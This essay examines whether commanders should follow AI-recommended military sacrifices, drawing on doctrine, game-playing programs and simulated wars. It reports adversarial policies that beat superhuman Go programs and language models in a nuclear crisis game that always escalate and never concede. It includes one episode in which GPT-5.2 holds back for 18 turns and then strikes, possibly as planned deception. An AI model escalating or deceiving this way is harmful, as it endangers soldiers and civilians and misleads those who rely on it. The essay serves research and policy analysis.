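# Military Sacrifices Recommended by AI: Whether Commanders Should Follow Them and Who Answers for the Losses

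## Sacrifice in war and plans recommended by machines

Armed forces increasingly use software to help plan operations, and it can recommend a whole plan as well as supply the facts for one. Some plans accept a loss now for a better chance of winning later. The commander might leave a unit behind to delay the enemy, give up a position or abandon a town. The main question is whether she should follow a machine that recommends such a loss, above all when neither she nor her staff can see why the plan would work. Other questions depend on that one: what a human decision-maker adds, whether the act would be lawful under the law of armed conflict (the rules on conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law), and who answers for the dead if the plan fails.

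### What counts as a sacrifice

A sacrifice is a loss that a commander accepts in advance because she expects it to bring a larger gain later. If she sends a patrol down a road she believes to be clear and loses it to a mine, she has taken a risk but has not made a sacrifice.

American joint doctrine, in Marine Corps University's summary, defines risk as the probability and consequence of an event that harms something valued. In a gamble, that event may never happen and the commander hopes it won't, whereas in a sacrifice the harm is part of the plan. A rearguard that holds a pass while the army escapes will take casualties even if everything goes as intended. Most sacrifices also involve a gamble, because the commander can roughly foresee the losses but may not get what she hopes to gain from them.

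A loss is a blunder if a competent commander could not have expected it to achieve anything. This depends on what the commander had reason to believe at the time, so a sacrifice can fail without having been a blunder, and an army can blunder and still win by luck. Machine advice makes blunders harder to identify, because what the commander had reason to believe then depends on how much she had reason to trust the machine.

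Military sacrifices also differ from political concessions, in which a government gives up something, such as territory, in exchange for something from the opponent, such as a ceasefire. A general who abandons a town to counter-attack from better ground has made no agreement with the enemy and intends to defeat the army that enters it.

### Whose loss it is

The moral and legal significance of a loss depends on who bears it. The simplest case is a commander's own soldiers. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson points out that people who join a professional force consent to high levels of personal risk under orders, and that their consent plays no further part once they deploy. In return, their superiors owe them a duty of care to expose them only to the danger that the campaign's objectives require. (This account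 applies less well to conscripts, who never gave that consent.) A commander also decides how to divide the danger among her soldiers. Simpson argues that when a machine recommends a plan outside the range that human commanders would consider, the plan will almost inevitably make some soldiers safer by putting others in more danger, and the soldiers concerned may never find out.

Civilians on the commander's own side have not accepted such terms, and protecting them is a large part of an army's purpose. If she gives up their town, they may come under enemy fire or enemy rule. An empty ridge can change hands with little harm to anyone, but the fall of a city can be a human and political disaster, so a government may reasonably want to make that decision itself. The proportionality rule, the law's best-known limit on civilian harm, is also hard to apply to a withdrawal because it governs attacks.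 It forbids those whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated.

The word "sacrifice" ordinarily suggests giving up something of one's own, and civilians on the enemy's side fit that idea least. The commander has no authority over them, and they stand to gain little from her victory. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states that any use of force must respect proportionality, the distinction between civilians and combatants, and the duty to take precautions, whatever technology is used. Simpson, writing about autonomous weapons, adds the moral limit that a military may not make its own personnel safer by shifting the danger onto people who are not liable to be killed.

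A program that maximises a single figure, such as the chance of victory, will ignore all these differences unless its designers build them in. Simpson remarks that the choice of what to optimise, which matters little in a board game, matters a great deal elsewhere.

### How a headquarters chooses a plan

In military planning, a course of action is a complete option for carrying out a mission. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out how a headquarters develops several and how the commander picks one. She first confirms the mission, gives guidance and sets the criteria for choosing among them. A planning group from her staff works out what the enemy might do, then drafts rough courses of action.

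Each draft plan must pass five tests. It has to be feasible with the time, space and resources available, complete and in line with doctrine, clearly different from the other drafts, and suited to the mission. The last test is whether the plan is acceptable, and this is where the staff consider sacrifice. They ask whether the likely achievements justify expected consequences such as casualties, collateral effects, the impact on society and the likely media reaction. They should adjust or reject any draft that fails a test before it reaches the commander. If they cannot tell what a plan would achieve by giving up a company of soldiers, they can pass it only on trust.

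Staff officers wargame the surviving options, playing out each plan as a series of actions, reactions and counter-actions, ideally against both the enemy's most likely response and its most dangerous one. The wargame helps to produce a casualty estimate. NATO wants such estimates to cover the place, time and type of possible casualties, and connects them with morale and with the limits of political and public support for the operation. It also warns that a wargame neither validates nor invalidates a plan.

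The staff then recommend the option with the highest probability of success that stays within the commander's attitude to risk and within acceptable losses, including human losses. This method sets a limit on deaths rather than weighing each extra death against each extra percentage point in the probability of success. Setting that limit is a matter of judgement, mostly the commander's. She may accept the recommended option, modify it, merge it with another or order a new one. When she decides, she should explain her reasons, including the risks she has accepted.

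Practice can be much looser. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) draws on his experience of teaching the American version of the process to describe staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA [course of action] (with two throwaways)". The commander of such a staff gets one real plan and two that nobody expects her to choose. A machine's proposal might then be the only serious alternative she sees.

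### Where the software comes in

The ICRC defines decision-support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. A person may accept or reject what they produce. Wood, Robbins and colleagues, in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), date these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data. In a headquarters, they can sift intelligence, assemble a picture of the situation, and generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. NATO announced in August 2026 that one such platform, its Maven Smart System, had reached full operational capability. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), Allied headquarters had used it in exercises to improve their awareness of the situation and their decision cycle, which falls some way short of telling a general to abandon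 a company.

Simpson expects the more ambitious systems to sometimes confirm or modestly improve on a commander's likely choice, and sometimes to recommend something that looks wasteful or even dangerous. He imagines a system that sends a tank into a town where any trained officer would send infantry on foot, because it rates the chance of meeting enemy infantry there as very low and the tank's speed as decisive. The commander may see none of this reasoning. Simpson calls advice that looks wrong to experts but turns out to be decisive "unpredictable brilliance". His model for it is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which startled the experts watching. Before the outcome is known, such advice looks the same as bad advice.

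Most public argument about military AI concerns systems other than those that recommend plans, and Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type will not always apply to another. A system that nominates targets proposes people or objects to strike, and its typical error is a false positive, which can kill someone whom nobody had the right to attack. An autonomous weapon, in the US Department of Defense definition that Simpson quotes, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" once activated. Wood and colleagues think the main worries about the more limited autonomous weapons are reliability, predictability and mistaken targets.

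Advice on a plan differs from both in who is harmed by a mistake and in how someone could catch it. The commander's own troops are often the first to suffer. An analyst with enough time can check a nominated target against existing facts, such as what a building contains, but a plan depends on what the enemy will do over the coming days. Simpson makes the related point that a planning system is only as useful as its predictions of the adversary, and that no amount of training with it can reproduce the real adversary, who adapts.

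People usually describe human control over such systems in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop when the system can't act until a person approves, on the loop when it acts by itself while she supervises and can intervene, and out of the loop when it acts with neither approval nor supervision. A commander who receives a recommended plan is in the loop because nobody carries it out until she gives the order. She is in the loop even if she had only two minutes to consider the plan and her staff didn't understand it.

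A commander can make two opposite errors in responding to a machine's advice. Automation bias is relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe it as deference that replaces judgement, and fear that it will erode the practised intuition on which command depends. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice even when it should be followed. Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is. For surprising plans in a real war, there may be no measure of that accuracy, so an observer cannot easily tell whether a commander who refuses is prejudiced against the machine or sensibly cautious.

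### The bridge

In a hypothetical case, a commander has two plans, one from her staff and one from a decision-support system.

| | Staff's plan | System's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it orders | Everyone withdraws | A company of 120 stays to hold a bridge for 36 hours, without relief |
| Expected deaths | 40 | 105 in all |
| Chance that the campaign succeeds | 55% | 70% |
| Further deaths if the campaign fails | 600 | 600 |

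Expected deaths are averages over the ways the fighting might go, so the actual number could be higher or lower under either plan. The chance of success in the third row corresponds to a win probability in game-playing software, which is the program's estimate of its chance of winning the game from a given position. The system cannot give reasons for its plan that the staff can check.

### What evidence there is

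As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a commander in wartime following a machine's advice to accept a loss of this kind. Reporting on AI in the recent wars in Gaza and Iran deals mainly with targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein explains that the targeting systems serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring victory. The lack of public cases proves little, since armed forces keep much of this work secret. Even a well-documented case would be open to dispute because, as Simpson observes, once a commander has adopted one plan, nobody can find out what the other would have brought.

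The evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the problem. Games can show that programs find winning sacrifices that experts reject, though the rules are fixed and no one dies. Simulated wars give some idea of how AI planners treat losses in a more warlike setting, but they are only as good as their models of war. History provides real sacrifices with real consequences, but human commanders made all of them. Experiments on military personnel can measure when people follow a machine's advice, though with no lives at stake. Systems already in use show what human approval amounts to under pressure, mostly in the choice of targets. None of this evidence can settle what a commander ought to do, which is a matter for moral argument, or what the law permits, which depends on legal texts and judgments. Those legal sources also bear on who answers for the losses. They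 include the rules on command responsibility, which make commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. They are also relevant to the worry about a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine shaped the decision.

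## Evidence from games: why programs give up pieces to win

Chess players sacrificed pieces long before computers did. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021) used chess engines to check the play of Anatoly Karpov, the twelfth world champion, and found nearly all of his moves optimal. Mikhail Tal was famous for unsound sacrifices, which depended on the opponent making mistakes in a complicated position. After a game, anyone can check whether a sacrifice was sound by returning to the position and playing out the alternative. Commanders can't replay a battle this way, so games are the best place to find out whether a machine's sacrifices are sound.

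### How a program learns to sacrifice

Traditional chess engines count material. Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer championship, scored a position on features its programmers had chosen, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king, and searched ahead for the line with the best score. It would give up a queen only if the search found enough gains in those features to make up for the loss.

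DeepMind's AlphaZero had no such list. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started with only the rules of chess and at first made random moves against itself. After each game, it recorded a win as +1, a draw as 0 or a loss as −1, and adjusted a neural network so that the network's predictions from the positions in that game came closer to the actual result. After 44 million games, the network could estimate from a position alone how the game was likely to end.

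The network is also used to select moves worth examining. Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations, in which it looked ahead through likely moves and replies and averaged the network's estimates for the positions it reached. Moves with better averages received more simulations, and in matches the program played the move with the most.

AlphaZero does not use piece values. Losing its queen lowers its estimated win rate only because the side without a queen usually loses, and it will give up the queen in a position where that isn't so. In its 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero resigned once its estimated win rate fell to 5%, while Stockfish resigned once it had rated itself the equivalent of nine pawns behind for ten moves in a row. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

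*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a queen sacrifice in a line that AlphaZero calculated. White lets Black take the queen and gets a bishop, a knight and a pawn in return. On the beginners' scale (nine points for a queen, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn), White is two points down. White still has the better position, because Black has exposed the king by moving a pawn one square. AlphaZero had provoked that move with its bishop a few moves earlier. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

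With made-up estimates, the program's choice in such a position looks like this:

| | Keep the queen | Give up the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Material afterwards | Level | Two points down |
| Estimated result, from −1 to +1 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| The same estimate as a percentage score | 55% | 70% |

The percentage counts a draw as half a win. An engine that used only the first row would keep the queen, whereas AlphaZero uses only the estimated result. It may need many simulations to reach the estimate of +0.40. Suppose the first 50 simulations of the sacrifice average −0.20, because the attack on the king has not yet made progress, and the next 350 search further and average +0.49. The overall average is then about +0.40, which is higher than the estimate for the quiet move.

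A program that stops searching early can therefore miss a good sacrifice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program trained in the same way as AlphaZero, by running its network without search on thousands of puzzles. In many, the right move ranked first partway through the network's computation but fell behind a safer one in the final stages. Sacrifices featured in 57% of these puzzles, against 26% of those the network solved. The network had apparently learned a general preference for safer moves, which serves it well in ordinary positions. With enough search, the full program recovered the lost solutions, but search does not always find a sacrifice. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions and still missed a forced checkmate, because the line contained a sacrifice whose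 benefit appears only at the very end. If a planning system worked similarly, its failure to propose a sacrifice would be weak evidence that no good one existed.

### When a later gain outweighs a loss now

In general, a sacrifice pays when

p × G × γ^d > L

L is the immediate loss and G is the later gain, measured in the same units. The sacrifice raises the probability of the gain by p, and the gain comes after a delay of d moves. The program multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), which is at most 1, for each move of delay.

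Suppose losing 10 points now adds 40 percentage points to the chance of gaining 50 points ten moves later. If future points are not discounted, the expected gain is 20 points, so the sacrifice is worthwhile. With a discount of 5% per move, the expected gain shrinks to about 12 points and the sacrifice is still worthwhile. If the gain is twenty moves away, however, its discounted value is only about 7 points, and the program should not make the sacrifice.

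AlphaZero is an extreme case. A win counts the same whenever it comes, so γ is 1, and losing a piece carries no penalty in itself, so L is 0. Even a slight improvement in the estimated result therefore justifies any loss of pieces.

OpenAI Five's training did include a penalty for death. The program played Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base, and in 2019 it beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a hero lost 1 point when it died. Each hero gained 5 points if its team won and lost 5 if the other side won, a difference of 10. The designers expressed the discount on later rewards as a time horizon, and a reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its face value.

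Leaving aside the scheme's other rewards, these figures determine when a hero should die for its team. If victory is three minutes away and a hero counts only its own score, its death must raise the chance of victory by at least 27 percentage points to be worthwhile with a three-minute horizon. With a twelve-minute horizon, 13 points are enough. The designers could also make the heroes share their rewards. When all rewards are shared equally, one death lowers each hero's score by only a fifth of a point, and the thresholds drop to about 5 and 3 percentage points. How readily the program sacrificed a hero thus depended heavily on two settings chosen by its designers. They found that longer horizons won more games, with diminishing returns towards the top of the range they tried.

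### What the programs did in play

AlphaZero's sacrifices soon became famous. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, writes that AlphaZero gives up pieces early for a long-term advantage, sometimes with open lines towards the enemy king as the only immediate return. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) records a starker case, under experimental rules that let a side capture its own pieces. AlphaZero took one of its own pawns to make room for a bishop.

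Experts can learn some of these ideas. Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters puzzles taken from AlphaZero's play, showed them the program's lines, and then set them new puzzles on the same themes. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, so the individual figures are rough. One grandmaster failed to learn the theme of playing for space and activity while behind in material, finding AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missing it in another afterwards. The results suggest that a staff might come to understand a machine's odd plans by studying many examples, though a headquarters in the middle of a campaign has neither the examples nor the time to study them.

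In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone unusually far from the edge of the board. This move, known as Move 37, was not a sacrifice, because AlphaGo gave up nothing by playing it. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human expert would have played there. Fan Hui, a professional who was judging the match, said afterwards that humans never play the move "because it's bad", though he couldn't say why it was bad. AlphaGo won the game and the match.

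Move 37 shows that top experts can be wrong about a strong move for reasons they can't state, and a commander should keep that in mind before she rejects a strange plan. It has no bearing on whether a loss is justified. Its reputation also comes partly from hindsight, since people remember the strange moves that won. Simpson notes that some observers thought the game was still balanced well after the move, and that commentators only later called it the turning point.

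AlphaGo ignores the margin of victory, which is more worrying for soldiers. Simpson explains that it will choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. Silver and colleagues confirm that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, optimised the probability of winning. A military planner with the same objective would choose a 90% chance of saving the capital but losing the army over an 89% chance of saving both.

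Poker is closer to war in that the players hide their cards. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals, varied its bets far more than they did and sometimes bet twenty times the amount already in the pot. It also made minimal bets that professionals had long considered poor play. According to Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, human players later tried to copy these strategies and often couldn't make them work. Some tactics succeed only when the player carries them out as precisely as the program would, so a commander who adopts half of a machine's plan and improvises the rest may find that it fails.

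The nearest military example comes from simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced fighter pilot in every round (5–0 in Simpson's account, 15–0 in Scharre's). It won with head-on gunshots, a tactic it had found by itself. Air forces forbid pilots to take such shots in training because the aircraft might collide, and one pilot called them "almost impossible" for humans. Flying head-on at an enemy is a risk rather than a sacrifice, since the plan is to survive, and a collision in a simulator kills nobody. But the trials do show that a program will use a tactic that people have ruled out for their own safety. Simpson says it is a separate question whether the tactic would work as well with real aircraft.

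OpenAI Five took similar risks with its heroes. Human players tend to pull back a hero that is close to death, but Berner and colleagues noticed that the program seemed to be good at judging when attacking with one was worth the danger. It could also rely too heavily on a human teammate. In an exhibition match that OpenAI staged with mixed teams of humans and programs, a player called Sheever reported that a program-controlled teammate "gave his life for me at some point". She said it had come to help her as though she knew what she was doing, and she didn't.

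### Where war differs from a game

All these programs practised on the same game they would later play. AlphaZero was given the exact rules of chess, so its 44 million training games were real games, and what it learned from them applied to the next one. A military planning program cannot practise on real wars. It has to train or search in a model of war, and any mistake in the model, such as one about morale or how fast a river rises, will affect its estimates of success.

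Even small changes in a game can make a program play badly. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, although the same training method works for both. OpenAI had to modify OpenAI Five more than twenty times in ten months, partly because the game's publisher kept changing the rules. In one match, the audience chose the program's heroes and picked a bad team. The program used its familiar tactics, which didn't suit those heroes, and lost. Scharre expects this brittleness to be a serious handicap in war, where the enemy may do things that no designer foresaw.

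Computer strategy games answer part of this objection. Dota 2 hides most of the map from each side, and a game takes about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in chess. The program OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, many of whom were presumably trying to find its weaknesses. Such programs can therefore handle hidden information and long plans. But OpenAI Five played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and it had an exact copy of the game to practise on.

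Game pieces also differ from soldiers. A pawn has no interests. A dead hero in Dota 2 comes back after a wait, so even the 1-point penalty for dying was a penalty for lost time. It is reasonable for AlphaZero to value a queen only by how much the piece adds to the chance of winning, because nothing else about it matters. Valuing a company of soldiers the same way leaves out almost everything that makes the decision to sacrifice them hard.

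### Putting a price on lives

Somebody must therefore specify for a planning program what counts as success and how much each loss matters, because otherwise it will give soldiers' deaths no weight when it compares plans.

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), DeWees, Umphres and Tung, three US Air Force officers, divide a decision into four steps: list the options, list the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each result is worth. They would give the first three mainly to machines, which handle long lists and probabilities better than people do. They would reserve the fourth for humans. It requires a value trade-off, which means putting the military objective and the lives that may be lost pursuing it on a single scale so that a program can compare them.

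In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to the loss of one of her own fighter jets. Sinking one carrier without loss scores 1,000, and so does sinking two carriers and losing two fighters, so she ought to be indifferent between these outcomes. If she strongly prefers one of them, her numbers don't express her values and she should change them before a program acts on them. The authors want commanders to make many such comparisons in advance and record the results. They argue that the commander then remains responsible for the ethics of the choice, even if the program makes it at machine speed.

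In the bridge example, the choice of plan depends on which deaths she counts. Under the system's plan, 65 more people are expected to die at first than under the staff's plan, but the campaign's chance of success rises by 15 percentage points. If she counts only those deaths, the system's plan is better when she values the campaign's success at more than 433 lives (65 divided by 0.15). If she also counts the 600 further deaths that would follow a failed campaign, the expected deaths are 310 under the staff's plan (40 plus 45% of 600) and 285 under the system's plan (105 plus 30% of 600). The system's plan, which gives up the company, then saves 25 lives on average, so she can prefer it without assigning any value to victory itself.

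That is a real argument for the sacrifice, but it depends on the system's estimate of a 70% chance of success. If the true chance is below about 66%, the system's plan loses more lives than the staff's. No one has shown that a program can forecast a campaign to within about four percentage points.

Better estimates would not solve the method's other problems. Assigning a fixed value to each loss treats the tenth fighter lost as no worse than the first, although losing the tenth might leave a fleet undefended. It also permits any number of deaths if the objective is valuable enough. NATO's limit on acceptable losses avoids this problem, and a program could combine the two by assigning a value to each loss and capping the total. A single value per life also ignores whose life it is. Breaking Defense, reporting on a conference at the US Army War College, asks how many American soldiers' deaths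 a commander would accept to save 100 civilians. A program that minimises several kinds of harm at once must weigh such deaths against each other, whether or not anyone has considered what the weights should be.

Designers of game-playing programs have used their own judgment to decide how many points each gain or loss is worth. Berner and colleagues drew up the list for OpenAI Five at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game. The program's team gained 6 points for destroying a type of building called a barracks and 5 for winning. It lost 2 points when its courier, a unit that carries supplies, was killed, twice the penalty for a hero's death. The designers could tell that the list worked well because they could watch the program win or lose thousands of games. A commander cannot repeat a battle thousands of times, so she might never find out that she had set the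 wrong penalty for losing soldiers.

### How superhuman programs lose

An opponent can also deliberately make a win estimate wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. These programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into blunders that lost the game. The same method worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

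Later attempts to fix this weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat it in 92% of games. The researchers then put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 81% of the time. A program built on a different type of neural network was vulnerable too. More search made the programs harder to beat, but a newer KataGo using a very large search still lost 56% of its games. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible but would probably need significant design changes.

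These attackers could consult their victim's network as often as they liked. An enemy in war might not have that access, and would first have to steal the planning system or build a similar one. But an army at war has far stronger reasons than a research team to look for such weaknesses, and they should have been easy to fix in Go, which has fixed rules and a limited choice of moves.

In one of the new attacks, KataGo repeatedly gave its opponent two stones for no good reason, which looked much like a sacrifice but led to disaster. Anyone who had learned from Move 37 to trust a superhuman program's strange moves would have let it continue. Most of the other attacks set traps that human players easily avoid, so a person with the power to overrule the program could have saved many of those games, but that person would also have overruled Move 37 if they had shared Fan Hui's first opinion of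 it.

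## Evidence from simulated wars: how AI planners treat losses

Armed forces and researchers have also tested AI planners in simulations that resemble war more closely than Go or Dota 2 does. In some tests the program receives a mission, a map and a list of forces and writes a plan, and in others it plays the leader of a state in a crisis. Many of these planners are language models, which learn from large amounts of text rather than from playing one game millions of times. None of the tests described here produced a clear case of a planner recommending a sacrifice, although one planner lost more of its own units than rival programs did, and others never made a concession even when they were losing.

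### An army planner that lost more units

COA-GPT was an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, a plain-English mission to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. They also gave it a description of the terrain, short extracts from military doctrine, and the type and position of every unit. Within seconds the model returned a named plan, a summary of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. An order could send the unit to a location, fighting any enemy it met on the way, or against a particular enemy. The commander could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

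COA-GPT's instructions required the model to explain why each plan was acceptable, meaning that the plan balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained. NATO staffs apply much the same test when they consider a sacrifice. But COA-GPT simulated a plan to estimate losses only after the commander had approved it, whereas a NATO staff wargames its options before the commander chooses. A commander who used COA-GPT this way would have no estimate of the deaths when approving a sacrifice.

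The simulator was a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. The friendly side gained 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each of its units that retreated over a bridge or died. This scoring rewards risky attacks: a unit that crosses, destroys one enemy and then dies earns a net 10 points, while a unit that stays on the home bank earns none.

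Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with programs trained on this battle, one of which had played it 112,000 times. Working from text alone, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the trained programs. With human corrections, its best version came within 3.4% of the expert's average score. With or without corrections, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than either the trained programs or the expert. Since it destroyed about as many enemy units as the other programs, its higher score presumably came from getting more units over the bridges and keeping them there.

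Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses arose because it could not change its orders during a battle, though the totals alone could be read as a sign that it had learned to trade units for success. COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, and the unit followed it until the battle ended, even if it met far more resistance than expected. The other programs and the expert could give new orders throughout, and the expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

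### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has tested newer software against human crews in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, held in 2025, the task was to pick the best available weapon to destroy each identified target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official press release by Henley, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each offered more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, although a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, a crew given 300 options would have to find and discard about 90 invalid ones.

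The third experiment, in autumn 2025, was closer to a commander's planning. Software tools from six companies and crews from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting warship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". The crews took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

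The gap is impressive but overstates the software's advantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the programme, said that the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had also reformatted all the data beforehand so that its tool could read it. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

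Neither press release gives a figure for the losses the plans would have caused. After the second experiment, Ohlund said he hoped the next one would help show "material gain/loss", so the Air Force wants its software to present such trade-offs. Henley (2026) describes a later two-week sprint as a way to speed up strikes and software purchases.

Validity is also an awkward measure for surprising plans. If the Air Force's assessors judged plans by accepted tactics, they would have marked a brilliant sacrifice as an error, just as Fan Hui first thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was bad. A tool that scores 97% on such a test rarely proposes anything experts would reject. That is a good reason to trust its routine plans, but it gives commanders little guidance on whether to follow a recommendation to abandon a company.

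### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most detailed recent study, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The language models played 329 turns across 21 games and wrote about 780,000 words explaining their moves.

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and then predicted what the opponent would do. Next it announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a list of 30, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only the descriptions, while the game used hidden values to calculate the result. The ladder included these steps:

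| Hidden value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Unconditional withdrawal, with reparations |
| −38 | Limited Tactical Withdrawal | Leave forward outposts |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | Full-scale assault |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
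| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that sometimes caused nuclear-level actions to escalate by accident.

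Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the start line, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne calls the result "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

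GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. In games with a fixed last turn, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't entirely separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

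### Why refusing to concede is different

The models' record on concessions is weak evidence of whether they would recommend a sacrifice, because a general who rejects every ceasefire may still leave a company behind to hold a bridge.

Some of Payne's eight options could serve either purpose. A commander might abandon forward outposts to appease the enemy or to fight from a stronger line further back, but the second reason hardly existed in this game. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. Withdrawal could preserve some forces by reducing the intensity of the fighting, but the game had no better ground to fall back to and no way to trap an enemy who advanced too far. In the inequality for games, the later gain G was close to zero, so even an excellent player would have had little reason to accept the loss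 L.

The briefings also discouraged withdrawal. The models read in one that backing down would make allies defect, in another that the side with less territory on the last turn would lose everything, and in a third that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". Human players given the same briefings might also have refused to concede, but Payne did not run the games with people.

A few episodes look more like sacrifices. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched multiple tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted that it would hold back. Giving up ground early to make this surprise possible would count as a sacrifice, but GPT-5.2's written reasons for the strike were that it was losing territory and had almost run out of turns. Payne leaves open whether it had planned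 the deception.

Claude provides two other possible examples of accepting a loss for a later advantage. In a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack, it opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and later won. It said the intelligence might be wrong, so its aim was to avoid a needless war rather than to gain an advantage later. In a game between two Claude players, one fell almost four points behind, close to the five-point deficit that ends the game, and recovered by threatening the other side's cities. That player had not accepted the deficit in advance as part of a plan to recover.

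The models accepted heavy losses among their own forces, at least implicitly. Under Payne's rules, if both sides used nuclear weapons at the lowest level, each lost about 23% of its conventional strength in that turn. A player who knowingly accepts such losses for territory is sacrificing a great many soldiers. Yet the reasoning Payne quotes is nearly all about territory, credibility and the opponent's resolve, and it hardly mentions the model's own troops, so it is hard to call this a decision about their lives.

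### What such games are evidence of

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating contests between language models as wargames. In their view, a wargame is a method for studying human judgement under pressure, and one without human players can provide data only about the models. They find the models' escalation unsurprising because the training material contains far more about standing firm than about backing down. The classic texts of nuclear strategy deal with threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and few authors explain how to tolerate a defeat.

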